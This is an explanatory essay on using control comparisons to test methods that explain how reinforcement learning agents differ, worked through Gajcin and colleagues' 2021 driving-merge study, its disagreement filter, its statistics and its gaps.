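# Testing explanations of agent behaviour with control comparisons

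## What is a control comparison, and why do explanations of agents need one?

A control comparison is a test for methods that explain how two artificial agents differ. The tester picks two agents that should not differ in the respect the method is meant to explain, and runs the method on them as usual. If the method still reports a difference, that report is wrong, and the method's reports about other agents deserve less trust. Laboratory scientists call this a negative control.

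Suppose two programs, A and B, have each learned to drive a simulated car and merge into a lane where another car is already driving. A tends to speed up and merge in front, B tends to slow down and merge behind, and in many traffic situations they choose different actions. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that turns disagreements between such programs into statements about what each one prefers. It may well be true that A prefers speed, but the disagreements alone do not establish it. B might be a bad driver that brakes because it has learned nothing better. The two actions might also be about equally good, so that chance differences in training determined which one each program chose. In the driving study, even policies trained on the same reward for the same number of steps disagreed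 well over a thousand times.

### Agents, rewards and policies

Programs like these learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard definitions. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state. For the merging car, the state lists the position, speed, heading and steering angle of both vehicles. The agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Training aims to increase the total reward over time, called the return.

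A designer has to write the reward, which is awkward for driving because several things matter at once. One solution is to add up separate terms for progress, distance to the other car and so on, each multiplied by a weight. Raising the weight on progress far enough tends to make the trained driver more aggressive. Here, a policy's "preference" means only how it trades one objective against another, and doesn't imply that the car wants anything.

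A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. Many agents derive theirs from Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking that action there and following its policy afterwards, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. An agent that acts greedily takes the action with the highest Q-value. Q-learning, a common training algorithm, corrects the estimates after every step:

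Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, γ the discount on future reward and α the size of the correction; the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. Suppose the current estimate for speeding up is 10, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 12, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 10 to 10.18. If the estimate for holding speed is 10.17, a greedy agent speeds up every time it is in this state. An observer would see the same behaviour if the gap between the two estimates were five points instead of 0.01.

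The number of training steps measures how much of this experience an agent has had. Some studies count episodes instead, where an episode is one complete run, such as one game. A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator. It determines, among other things, the initial weights of the neural network that stores the Q-values and which actions the agent tries at random early in training. Two runs with the same reward and number of steps but different seeds therefore give the agent different experiences, and can produce different policies.

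A shared task does not guarantee similar policies either. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) reports that in one game with an adversary, agents on the same side ended up with policies nearly as different from each other as those of opponents. Team-mates may have divided the work, so this is weak evidence about agents that train alone, but it is still a reason not to infer different goals from different actions.

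### One decision, a whole policy, and a contrast

An explanation can concern a single decision ("why did the car brake just then?") or a whole policy ("how does this car drive?"). These are usually called local and global explanations. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) write a local explanation as e(f(x)), which explains the output of a model f for one input x, and a global explanation as e(f), which explains the model itself.

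"A prefers speed" is a global claim, and one burst of acceleration can't establish it, because a very cautious driver who saw a gap might also accelerate. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a pattern that no local explanation can capture: a music recommender that answers a tenth of all requests with the same pop song. The habit needs explaining, even though each single choice is harmless and has nothing in it to explain.

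Explanations also tend to be contrastive. According to *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), someone who asks why a vehicle took road A wants to know why it took that road instead of another, and the answer (it saved time) emerges only from working out how long the other route would have taken. Philosophers call the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Rachum and colleagues add the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, which requires a good answer to cite a cause that is present in the history of the fact and absent from the history of the foil. A lit cigarette in the hay can explain why one barn burned down while its neighbours stood, but oxygen cannot, because all the barns had it.

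If the fact is a whole policy, the foil has to be a whole policy too. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) constructs the foil policy from the user's question. A user might ask why an agent on a grid goes up and then right instead of going right until it meets a wall and then up. The method adds a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user named, derives a foil policy from the altered values, simulates both policies and lists the consequences that only one of them produces.

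The other option is a second trained agent. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) compares two agents through their disagreement states, where the two policies choose different actions. The program follows one agent through the environment, checks at every step what the other would have done, and shows users short clips of the disagreements that lead the two furthest apart. The ranking matters because many disagreements have little lasting effect. For example, one agent may overtake on the left and the other on the right, but a few steps later both are in the same place.

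Lipton's condition also shows how such a comparison can go wrong. In the explanation "A prefers speed", the supposed cause is a different weighting of objectives, present in A and absent in B. If both agents were trained on the same reward for the same time, there is no such difference in the reward to explain their behaviour, however many disagreement states there are.

### Ability, preference and the pairs that test for them

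Gajcin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of difference between policies. In a difference of ability, one policy performs the task worse because it has learned less. In a difference of preference, both policies are competent but follow different strategies because they weigh the objectives differently. The two can be hard to tell apart in driving, where a car may go fast because its policy favours speed or because it never learned to brake. A summary that ranks disagreements by their consequences, as Amitai and Amir's does, will show that the policies disagree but not which kind of difference is the cause.

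Testing whether a method distinguishes the two classes requires pairs of policies for which the right answer is known in advance. A control pair consists of two policies that should not differ in the respect the method is meant to explain, so any difference it reports in that respect is a false positive. A positive comparison is a pair with a known difference, which the method should report. Both are necessary because a method that never reported a difference would pass every control.

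Laboratories use controls in the same way. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming a biofilm, a protective layer that can make them harder to kill. Some wells on the plate get no compound, so the film should grow unhindered. Others get an antibiotic known to stop it completely. If the film fails to grow in the first set of wells, or grows in the second, the results for the new compounds may be worthless.

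Whether a pair of agents is a positive comparison or a control depends on what is being tested. Amitai and Amir trained agents to play Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. One agent trained for 2,000 episodes and averaged 110,000 points; another, trained on the same reward for 1,000 episodes, averaged 50,000. This was a positive comparison because they were testing whether people could pick out the better player. When testing a method meant to find preferences, the same kind of pair is a control, and Gajcin and colleagues used undertrained drivers for this purpose.

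| Pair of policies | Question: do they differ in preference? | Question: do they differ in ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Different reward weights, both competent | Positive comparison | Control pair |
| Same reward, same number of training steps | Control pair | Control pair |
| Same reward, different numbers of training steps | Control pair, if shorter training lowers ability and changes nothing else | Positive comparison, if the shorter training leaves one agent worse |

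The entries are assumptions about what training does, and some are more likely to be true than others. Knowing the reward an agent was trained on isn't enough to know what policy it learned.

*Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) brought the laboratory practice of using negative controls into epidemiology, where researchers cannot standardise conditions as they can at the bench. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates its definition, under which a negative control must lack the causal effect under study and must also be exposed to the same sources of error as the real comparison. For agents, this second requirement rules out the simplest control, a policy compared with an exact copy of itself. If both copies act deterministically, they never disagree, so a method that works from disagreements cannot produce a wrong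 explanation and passes automatically. A useful control pair disagrees often, for reasons other than the one the method is meant to detect.

### Two ways for an explanation to fail

Besides producing false positives, a method can fail by giving the same explanation for agents that are different. Suppose a tool is meant to mark the parts of the screen that mattered to an agent's decision, but it actually marks whatever has sharp outlines. On a control pair, it produces identical pictures for both agents, so it shows no false difference and gets a perfect score, even though the pictures contain no information about either agent. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes a randomisation check that exposes this failure by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and seeing whether the explanation changes.

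The reverse is also possible, so neither test can replace the other. A tool that printed a preference at random would pass the randomisation check, since its output changes whenever anything does, but it would fail on control pairs.

### Why a plausible explanation does not vouch for itself

Looking at an explanation isn't enough to tell whether it is correct. A false explanation can look reasonable because it matches what the reader already expected. Someone who has just watched A merge in front of the other car will find "A prefers speed" convincing whether or not the method behind it works. A correct explanation can also look absurd if the model was badly trained. Yet many researchers have judged explanations by how they look. Nauta and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method, published between 2014 and 2020, and found that one in three evaluated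 it only with anecdotal evidence, meaning selected examples that look reasonable. About one in five ran a study with users.

Amitai and Amir's user studies show that people can watch genuine clips of an agent and form a coherent but wrong explanation of its behaviour. In the first study, one group saw a separate highlight reel for each Frogger agent, produced by an older method, and struggled to pick the better player. Their written comments suggest that they thought the strongest agent was indecisive and the weaker one had a plan. Amitai and Amir suspect this impression came from a single clip in which the strong agent's frog hops back and forth between logs. In the second study, on highway driving, the reel for an agent rewarded for keeping its distance happened to contain only scenes in the bottom lane, which another agent had been rewarded for using. As a result, participants did worse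 on one of the questions about that pair.

The best-known demonstration of the general point comes from neuroscience. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis picked out places in the brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many separate statistical tests without correcting for their number. The same output from a living subject could have been mistaken for a real finding, but everyone knew beforehand that a dead fish could not respond to the pictures. The right answer is harder to know when comparing two trained policies, and researchers have to infer it from how the policies were trained and how they behave.

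## How does a method separate differences in preference from differences in ability?

Gajcin and colleagues' method needs the two trained policies, their Q-values, and a simulator that can return to a saved state. It doesn't use the rewards the policies were trained on. The method collects disagreements between the policies, discards those that appear to reflect differences in ability, and uses the rest to produce a sentence describing the conditions each policy prefers.

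Methods of this kind are rare. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and found only two methods that compare one policy with another. One is Gajcin and colleagues' method, and the other is DISAGREEMENTS, the algorithm that produces Amitai and Amir's disagreement clips. Gajcin and colleagues took the first step of their method from DISAGREEMENTS.

### Collecting the disagreements

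Amitai and Amir define a disagreement state as a state s in which π_A(s) ≠ π_B(s), where π_A(s) and π_B(s) are the actions that policies A and B pick in s. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so no program can check every state. DISAGREEMENTS checks only the states that one agent, the Leader, reaches as it acts. When the other agent, the Disagreer, would choose a different action, it acts alone for a fixed number of steps while the program records the states it reaches. The program then returns the Disagreer to the disagreement state, and it follows the Leader until they disagree again.

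Gajcin and colleagues use the same scheme, with policy A in the lead:

1. Run A from the start of an episode, and in each state compute the action of both policies.
2. If the actions differ, save the state as s_d.
3. From s_d, follow A for k steps and store the last state reached, o_A.
4. Reset the simulator to s_d, follow B for k steps and store the last state reached, o_B.
5. Reset to s_d again, take A's action, and carry on from step 1 until the episode ends.

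The stored end states o_A and o_B are the outcomes of the disagreement. In the driving study, k was 10 and the program ran 1,000 episodes for each pair of policies.

Because control always returns to A, the program starts branches only from states that A's driving leads to. If A is a cautious car that drops back early, the program will seldom start a branch from a state where the car is alongside its neighbour, even if B would often get there. For this reason, Amitai and Amir run everything a second time with the roles reversed. Gajcin and colleagues describe no reversal, so swapping the labels A and B could in principle change what their method reports.

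The last step in the list also moves A forward by only one state. If the policies disagree there too, the program starts a new pair of branches, and A's new branch repeats nine of the ten states in its previous one. A long stretch of disagreement therefore enters the data as many nearly identical copies. DISAGREEMENTS produces the same repetition but removes much of it afterwards, because its output is a summary of five clips for a person to watch. It drops clips that begin or end in the same state as another clip, or that share more than a few states with one.

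### Why the ranking had to change

To choose its five clips, DISAGREEMENTS needs to know which disagreements matter. Two agents' Q-values may be on different scales, so Amitai and Amir first bring each agent's values into the range from 0 to 1:

Q′(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − min Q] / [max Q − min Q]

The minimum and maximum run over all states and actions. An agent's value for a state, V(s), is its highest Q′ in that state. The program adds the two agents' values for each end state and takes the absolute difference between the two sums as the importance of the disagreement.

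Suppose A's end state has a value of 0.9 by A's estimate and 0.8 by B's, while B's end state has values of 0.3 and 0.4. The sums are 1.7 and 0.7, so the importance is 1.0. Both agents' estimates are higher for A's end state, which helps identify the better player. Now suppose each agent's estimate is 0.9 for its own end state and 0.5 for the other's. Both sums are 1.4, so the importance is zero. A difference in preference should look like this second case, but DISAGREEMENTS would put it at the bottom of the list.

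Gajcin and colleagues therefore kept the collection procedure and replaced the ranking with a filter that looks for disagreements of the second pattern.

### The three conditions

The filter begins with a measure of how strongly the two policies disagree. It applies the softmax function to each policy's Q-values in the disagreement state. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and the share of action a is

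e^Q(a) / Σ e^Q(a′)

where the sum runs over all the available actions. Exponentiation exaggerates gaps, so an action a few points ahead of the rest takes nearly the whole. State importance is the mean of the two policies' largest shares:

I(s_d) = ½ [max softmax(Q_A(s_d)) + max softmax(Q_B(s_d))]

The filter also needs each policy's estimate of how good a state is. As in DISAGREEMENTS, this is the highest normalised Q-value there, V(s) = max Q′(s, a). A disagreement counts as preference-based if it meets all of the following:

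- I(s_d) > α
- |V_A(s_d) − V_B(s_d)| < β
- |V_A(o_A) − V_B(o_B)| < γ

The importance threshold α is meant to exclude near-ties. The greedy agent from the earlier example had estimates of 10.18 for speeding up and 10.17 for holding speed. If those were its only two actions, softmax would give them shares of 0.502 and 0.498, and a disagreement with this agent would be weak evidence of a difference in preference. With a gap of five points, the larger share would be 0.993.

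The second condition, with threshold β, requires the two policies to value the disagreement state similarly. If one policy values the state near the top of its range and the other near the bottom of its own, one of them may not have learned what can be achieved from there. The third condition compares the outcomes, each judged by the policy that reached it. It is meant for a case Gajcin and colleagues describe, in which two policies value a state similarly but choose different actions, and ten steps later one is in a far better position by its own estimate than the other is by its. They attribute that disagreement to the inferior ability of the policy that ends up worse off.

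This filter is sensible, but it can keep disagreements that come from ability and discard ones that come from preference. Two competent drivers with different reward weights may well put different values on the same state. Being close behind another car lowers the state's value for a policy with a heavy penalty on proximity but hardly changes it for one without. The second condition would discard that disagreement even though preference caused it. Gajcin and colleagues say they are looking for one particular type of disagreement that can represent a difference in preference, so missing some cases is compatible with their aim.

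The opposite error, finding a difference in preference where there is none, is more serious for a method that makes claims about preferences. Suppose merging in front and merging behind earn about the same total reward, and chance in training has led one policy to merge in front and the other to merge behind. Both could have a clear favourite action, with similar values for the disagreement state and for their outcomes. They would then meet every condition even though they learned from identical rewards. The method needs control pairs because its formulas do not include how a policy weighs its objectives.

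### From outcomes to a sentence

Each disagreement that survives the filter supplies two outcomes with a common starting point. The method takes the state features one at a time (the car's speed, for instance) and asks whether their values differ systematically between A's outcomes and B's. For continuous features like those in the driving task, it uses a paired t-test. The test subtracts B's value from A's within each pair and computes

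t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

where n is the number of pairs. Say six disagreements survive, and after ten steps A's car is faster than B's by 3, 2, 4, 3, 1 and 5 units. The mean difference is 3, the standard deviation about 1.41, and t about 5.2. With six pairs, any t beyond roughly 2.6 in either direction gives a p-value below 0.05, the study's threshold. Speed therefore goes into the explanation, and since A's mean is higher, the explanation attributes to A a preference for larger values.

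A template then joins the significant features into a sentence. For a safety-oriented policy compared with a more aggressive one, the published output lists states with smaller x (position across the road), y (position along it), h (heading) and v (speed), and larger u (steering angle). A reader can work out that the safety-oriented car ends up further back and slower, but the output doesn't name safety or speed as objectives, so the reader has to infer them.

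It is also doubtful that all five items are preferences. After ten steps, a slower car may be at an earlier stage of its lane change, so its sideways position, heading and steering angle would also differ, whether or not the reward distinguished them. The test finds features that differ between the outcomes, and the template labels each one a preference. The other five features of the driving state describe the second car, which drives straight at constant speed. Starting from the same state, it will reach the same place after ten steps whatever the learning agent does, unless one branch ends early. The sentence therefore lists every feature that had a real chance of differing.

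The t-test also has weaknesses. It assumes that the pairs are independent, but many are not because the branches overlap, and this makes differences look more certain than they are. A large n also makes trivial differences significant. With 900 independent pairs, a mean difference of about 7 per cent of the standard deviation is enough for significance, and the template doesn't state how large the difference is. If nothing passes the filter, the method runs no tests and produces no sentence, so whether it reports a false preference on a control pair depends first on the filter.

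### A worked example, and what happens when the rewards shrink

The following numbers are invented. As in the driving task, there are five actions: speed up, slow down, steer left, steer right and change nothing. In some state the Q-values, in that order, are

- policy A: (6, 2, 1, 1, 2)
- policy B: (2, 5, 1, 1, 2)

A speeds up and B slows down. Softmax gives A's choice a share of 0.95 and B's a share of 0.88, so the importance is about 0.92, which is above a threshold of 0.8.

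Suppose also that A's Q-values range from −2 to 8 over all states, and B's from −2 to 7. The normalised value of the state is (6 + 2)/10 = 0.80 for A and (5 + 2)/9 = 0.78 for B, a difference of 0.02, which is well within a β of 0.1. If the best Q-value is 7 in A's outcome and 6 in B's, the normalised outcome values are 0.90 and 0.89, and the filter classifies the disagreement as preference-based. If the best Q-value in B's outcome were only 3, its normalised value would be 0.56, which is 0.34 below A's. That gap would exceed γ, and the filter would classify the disagreement as ability-based.

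Now halve every reward in the task. A Q-value is an expected sum of rewards, so every Q-value halves as well, and each policy goes on choosing exactly the actions it chose before. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) gives the general result: multiplying all rewards by a positive constant multiplies the Q-values by that constant and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A network retrained on smaller rewards might in practice learn something slightly different, but the example involves no retraining and only expresses the same rewards in larger units. Even so, the importance changes a great deal:

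| Rewards | A's largest share | B's largest share | Importance | Above 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.64 | No |
| As given | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Doubled | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.997 | Yes |

This does not affect the second and third conditions, because normalisation divides the scale out. But a softmax distribution stays the same only if every entry changes by the same constant, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves. Halving takes 3 points off A's best action and 0.5 off its worst, so the softmax shares change.

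The filter therefore depends on the scale of the reward, which a designer can change without affecting which policy is best. An α of 0.8 that works for one task may reject or accept everything in another. Softmax policies of the kind Skalse and colleagues analyse multiply the values by an adjustable factor, the inverse temperature, before exponentiating. Doubling that factor would cancel the effect of halving the rewards, but the importance formula has no such factor. The problem is also specific to fixed thresholds. HIGHLIGHTS, the older summary method that Amitai and Amir used as their baseline, ranks states by the gap between the best and second-best Q-values, so halving the rewards halves every gap and leaves the ranking unchanged.

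The scale of the Q-values may be large in the driving task, where a successful merge earns 1,000 points and a crash loses 1,000. If the other four actions are tied, a policy's best action gets a share above 0.8 once it leads them by about 2.8 points, which is less than 0.3 per cent of the reward for merging. With an assumed discount of 0.99 per step, merging one step later reduces the discounted reward by about 10 points, and a lead of 10 points gives a share of 0.9998. If the Q-values are on the same scale as these rewards, the first condition probably excludes little, because even a minor advantage counts as high confidence.

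This matters less within the study than it would for someone applying the thresholds to a different task. The compared policies have the same merging and crash rewards, and only their reward weights for progress differ, so the scale should be similar from pair to pair.

### A mean is a poor test of two confidences

Gajcin and colleagues describe the first condition as requiring both policies to be highly confident in their decision, but the formula only requires their average confidence to be above α. With α at 0.8, if one policy is fully confident, the other's share only has to be above 0.6. For example, shares of 1.0 and 0.62 have a mean of 0.81 and pass.

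An action with a share of 0.62 can be nearly tied with another. If nearly all of the remaining 0.38 belongs to a single rival action, the two Q-values are only about half a point apart. The condition was meant to exclude such near-ties, but this one passes because the other policy is so certain. Applying the threshold to each policy separately would match the verbal description and require no extra computation.

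The averaging could matter especially for undertrained policies. A network that has learned little may have almost equal Q-values for all five actions, which makes its largest share about 0.2. Paired with a fully confident policy, it gives a mean of about 0.6 and fails. A half-trained network with a largest share of 0.62 would pass, and only the other two conditions could then identify it as the weaker driver.

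### What the paper leaves unsaid about normalisation

The only step Gajcin and colleagues describe for making different agents comparable is normalising Q-values to the range from 0 to 1 before estimating state values. They don't say which states they use to find the minimum and maximum, and that choice determines whether two of the three conditions have any effect.

Normalising within each state would set the best action in every state to 1 and the worst to 0. Since a state's value is its highest normalised Q-value, every state would have a value of 1 for both policies, whether it was a crash or a clean merge. The second and third conditions would compare 1 with 1 and always pass, leaving only the importance threshold. For the filter to work as described, the normalisation has to run over all states, as it does in Amitai and Amir's formula. Gajcin and colleagues probably did this, since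 they closely follow DISAGREEMENTS elsewhere. In a continuous task, though, "all states" can only mean a sample, such as the states visited during the runs, and a different sample would give different values.

The paper also does not specify whether the softmax takes raw or normalised Q-values. If the values were between 0 and 1, the largest possible share for one of five actions would be e/(e + 4), or about 0.40, reached when that action has a value of 1 and the rest have 0. No disagreement could then reach 0.8. Since the study found disagreements that passed, the softmax must have worked on a larger scale, presumably that of the raw values. The reward-scale problem therefore applies to the method as the study used it.

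Normalising over all states also has a drawback, because one extreme value stretches the whole range. If an agent's Q-values span −1,000 to 1,000, a threshold of 0.1 covers 200 points, and the filter will treat outcomes that far apart as similar. The normalised values are also relative to each agent's own best, so a bad driver's most promising state scores 1, just as an expert's does. The third condition therefore compares the agents' estimates of their own outcomes, not their actual performance. Amitai and Amir concede that without a ground truth the agents' estimates may be flawed. Their ranking at least combines both agents' estimates of each end state, whereas here each outcome is scored using only the estimates of the agent that produced it.

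Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the choice of thresholds, and they hope later versions will learn them from data. Until then, they suggest an α between 0.8 and 1.0 and values of at most 0.1 for β and γ. With α at exactly 1, the method would reject everything, because softmax shares stay below 1. The driving study used 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the most permissive setting in each range, which gave false positives more opportunity to occur on the control pairs than stricter values in those ranges would have.

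## What did the controls in the driving study find?

The controls produced no false positives. Gajcin and colleagues ran their method on eight control pairs of driving policies, which disagreed more than 18,000 times in total, and the filter classified none of those disagreements as preference-based. The filter did find preference-based disagreements between a cautious baseline and every policy that had learned to merge in front of the other car. These results are good evidence for the filter in one small task, but the controls didn't test the part of the method that writes the explanation, because none of their data reached it.

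### The merging task

The simulated road has three lanes, each 10 units wide. The learning agent's car starts in the middle lane and has to move into the right-hand lane, where a second car drives straight ahead at constant speed. Both cars start at a speed of 15, and the maximum is 20. At each step the agent can raise or lower its speed by 10 per cent, turn the steering wheel 3 degrees either way, or change nothing. The episode ends with a merge (+1,000 points) or a crash (−1,000), and the agent loses 10 points for driving off the road.

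The agent's reward also includes a weighted sum of five terms, which the study scales to lie between 0 and 1:

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the goal | Sideways distance to the centre of the right-hand lane | 5 |
| Distance to the other car | A quantity near 1 when the cars are close, falling towards 0 as they separate | 10 |
| Deviation from initial speed | Difference between current and starting speed | 20 |
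| Deviation from initial heading | Difference between current and starting steering angle | 50 |
| Progress | Distance covered along the road since the last step | p |

The published formula adds these terms with positive weights. That would reward a car for staying out of the right-hand lane and for driving close to its neighbour, so every term except progress is presumably a penalty.

The policies differ only in the progress weight p. The baseline, with p = 0, slows down and merges behind the other car, which lowers the risk of a collision. The speed term penalises both getting ahead and dropping back, because each requires a change of speed. Progress is the only term that directly favours getting ahead, so raising p far enough should produce a policy that speeds up and merges in front.

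### Training and comparisons

Gajcin and colleagues trained every policy with DQN (deep Q-network), a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the Q-values. For each value of p, they trained policies A and B for 100,000 steps each, the same as the baseline, and a third policy for only 10,000. They say that A and B perform the task almost optimally and that the undertrained policy learns no meaningful strategy, but they report no scores for any of them.

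The study set three goals for the method:

- It should detect differences between two policies with different preferences.
- It should detect none between two policies with the same preference.
- It should detect none between two policies of very different ability.

Each goal has its own comparison. A against the baseline is the positive comparison, A against B is a same-preference pair, and A against the undertrained policy is a training-time pair. Every comparison used data from 1,000 episodes and the same thresholds. For each comparison, the table gives the total number of disagreements and then the number that passed the filter.

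| p | A and baseline: total | Passed | A and B: total | Passed | A and undertrained: total | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 | 2,910 | 0 | 2,691 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,001 | 0 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 | 1,843 | 0 | 2,006 | 0 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 | 2,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |

### Why counting disagreements would fail

The same-preference pairs disagreed 8,753 times and the training-time pairs 9,698 times, so a tool that treated every disagreement as a preference would have reported 18,451 false positives. However, the method's final output is one sentence per pair of policies. Without the filter, it could have produced at most eight false sentences, each apparently backed by about two or three thousand disagreements.

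Reporting a preference only when two policies disagree unusually often would not work here either, because no cut-off on the number of disagreements separates the control pairs from the policies with a real difference in strategy. At p = 1, A and B learned from the same reward for the same number of steps, yet they disagreed 2,910 times, more than any policy disagreed with the baseline. Other control pairs disagreed less often than the policies with a real difference in strategy. The count also does not distinguish a competent policy from an incompetent one. At p = 2, A disagreed 2,000 times with B and 2,001 times with the undertrained policy.

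The main lesson of the study is that two policies can choose different actions thousands of times even when their training gives no reason to attribute different preferences to them. This holds whatever one thinks of the filter.

The filter was also strict on the positive comparisons. It passed about 7 per cent of the disagreements with the baseline at p = 2, 9 per cent at p = 3 and 34 per cent at p = 4. Even for the most aggressive driver, it rejected 1,829 disagreements with a policy that merges on the other side of the second car. Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation for these disagreements, since both policies are supposed to be competent. Some of the rejected cases may have been near-ties, and others may have been real differences in preference that the filter missed. The study has no independent label for any single disagreement, so it cannot distinguish the two.

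### Was the zero at p = 1 correct?

The method found no difference from the baseline (p = 1), although the two policies had different reward weights. The method may have failed to detect a real difference, or the small weight on progress might not have changed how the car drives.

Gajcin and colleagues recorded the average speed of the agent's car over the episode and the distance between the cars along the road at the moment of merging, which shows whether the agent's car went in front or behind. The p = 1 policy was the only one of the four that merged behind the other car, and the only one whose average speed stayed below the initial 15. It was the policy most like the baseline on both measures, so the method correctly reported no difference in strategy.

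This check is valuable because it doesn't depend on Q-values or thresholds. It supports the conclusion that one policy drives like the baseline and three don't, but it gives less support to finer readings of the counts. The policies at p = 2 and p = 4 both merge in front. The filter passed five times as many disagreements for the p = 4 policy, but the paper doesn't establish that this policy's preference for speed is five times as strong, or even much stronger.

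The p = 1 comparison is also weaker evidence than the planned controls, because Gajcin and colleagues decided what the correct result should be only after they had seen the actual one. If the filter had passed 50 disagreements, someone could have defended that result too by pointing out that the reward weights differed.

Behaviour changes abruptly between p = 1 and p = 2, even though the most that progress can add per step rises only from 1 point to 2, in a task where a merge earns 1,000. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a designer combines several objectives into one reward, small changes in the weights can lead to drastically different policies. But the behavioural check covers only one policy A at each weight, so the switch could also have appeared there because of chance in training. Another policy trained at p = 1 might have merged in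 front.

### One run per weight, and a missing row

Repeating the training with different random seeds would have addressed this, but the paper reports no such repetition. It has one A, one B and one undertrained policy for each weight. The same A appears in all three comparisons in its row, so an unusual A would affect the whole row.

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more systematic way to measure variation between runs. It trains several policies with the same algorithm and different seeds, computes how much each pair diverges on the states the policies reach, and averages the results. A similar design would have suited the driving study. Ten policies per weight would give 45 same-preference pairs where the study has one, although pairs that share a policy are not independent. The extra policies would also show how often a policy trained at p = 1 merges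 behind.

The results also omit one of the five values of p. The paper describes training and comparisons for p from 0 to 4, but its table starts at 1. At p = 0, policy A has the same reward and number of training steps as the baseline, so comparing the two would have added a same-preference pair. It would also have been the only comparison with the baseline where the design fixed "no difference" as the right answer in advance. Together with the usual two controls for p = 0, the missing row would have raised the number of control pairs from eight to eleven. The paper gives no reason for the omission. It may be harmless, but a sceptical reader would want to see these comparisons most.

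### Why did nothing pass?

Gajcin and colleagues report results for only one setting of the thresholds, and a count of zero doesn't show how close the control disagreements came to passing. If hundreds of them had an importance of 0.79, lowering α from 0.8 to 0.78 could have produced hundreds of false positives. Checking this would require no new training, because the program already stores the disagreements and could filter them again with other thresholds.

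The zeros on the same-preference pairs are also a little surprising. Two competent policies trained on the same reward should usually assign similar values to the state where they disagree and to the outcomes they reach. Most of their disagreements should therefore meet both of the filter's conditions about values, so only the importance threshold could reject them. If the policies disagreed only when their best actions were nearly tied, the threshold would have rejected those disagreements as intended. But in this task a lead of about three points may already count as high confidence, and it would be odd if none of thousands of varied disagreements exceeded the threshold.

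Normalisation might be responsible instead. If an extreme Q-value stretched one network's range, A and B could appear to value the same state differently when they don't. The filter would then have produced the right result for a reason unrelated to preference, and might not do so in another task. A count of how many disagreements failed each condition would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

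Two of the same-preference pairs disagreed exactly 2,000 times in 1,000 episodes, one training-time pair disagreed exactly 3,000 times, and another disagreed 2,001 times. The most likely explanation is that many episodes were near copies of each other. The second car always drives the same way, and a greedy policy always takes the same action in the same state. If the agent's car also starts from the same place, every episode is identical, and a pair that disagrees twice in one episode will disagree twice in all of them.

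This is an inference from the numbers. The paper doesn't state whether starting positions vary, and totals such as 2,910 and 1,843 mean that something varied in at least some of the comparisons. Even with small variations in the start, two policies could disagree at the same two moments in every episode. Whether the starts were identical or slightly different, 2,000 disagreements might come from little more than two distinct situations. The zeros would then be much less surprising and impressive, since the filter would have rejected the same handful of situations many times. The positive result at p = 4 may also come from a handful of repeated situations, since 927 preference-based disagreements in 1,000 episodes is close to one per episode.

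### The controls never tested the sentence

No control disagreement passed the filter, so the program never ran the t-tests or filled in the template for a control pair. The study shows that the filter blocked eight false explanations, but it didn't test what the later steps would do with disagreements that the filter passed by mistake.

Chance disagreements would probably show up as preferences, since two policies that take different actions from the same state will often end up in different places. Suppose a lower α had let through 100 disagreements in which A happened to steer early and B late. After ten steps, A's car would be further across the road each time, and the template would report a preference about x, the sideways position. Repeated episodes would make this worse. If the 100 pairs of outcomes were nearly identical, the differences within pairs would barely vary, and even a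 tiny average difference would produce a very large t.

A direct test would skip the filter and pass the control disagreements straight to the t-tests. The study had all the data for this. If the method still produced sentences for A and B, as seems likely, its only protection against false preferences would be the filter and its thresholds. If it produced none, the later steps would be a second safeguard.

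The positive evidence is also limited. The comparisons at p = 2, 3 and 4 should each have produced a sentence, but the paper includes only one. It compares a safety-oriented policy with a more aggressive one, whose value of p isn't given. Readers therefore can't check whether the three aggressive drivers received the same description, or whether the printed sentence is based on 182 disagreements or 927. Gajcin and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to use the explanations to choose between policies, which is one of the uses they propose.

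### Later work

No one appears to have published a replication or direct critique of the driving study. Gajcin and colleagues posted the seven-page paper in December 2021 and presented it at a workshop of the AAAI-22 conference.
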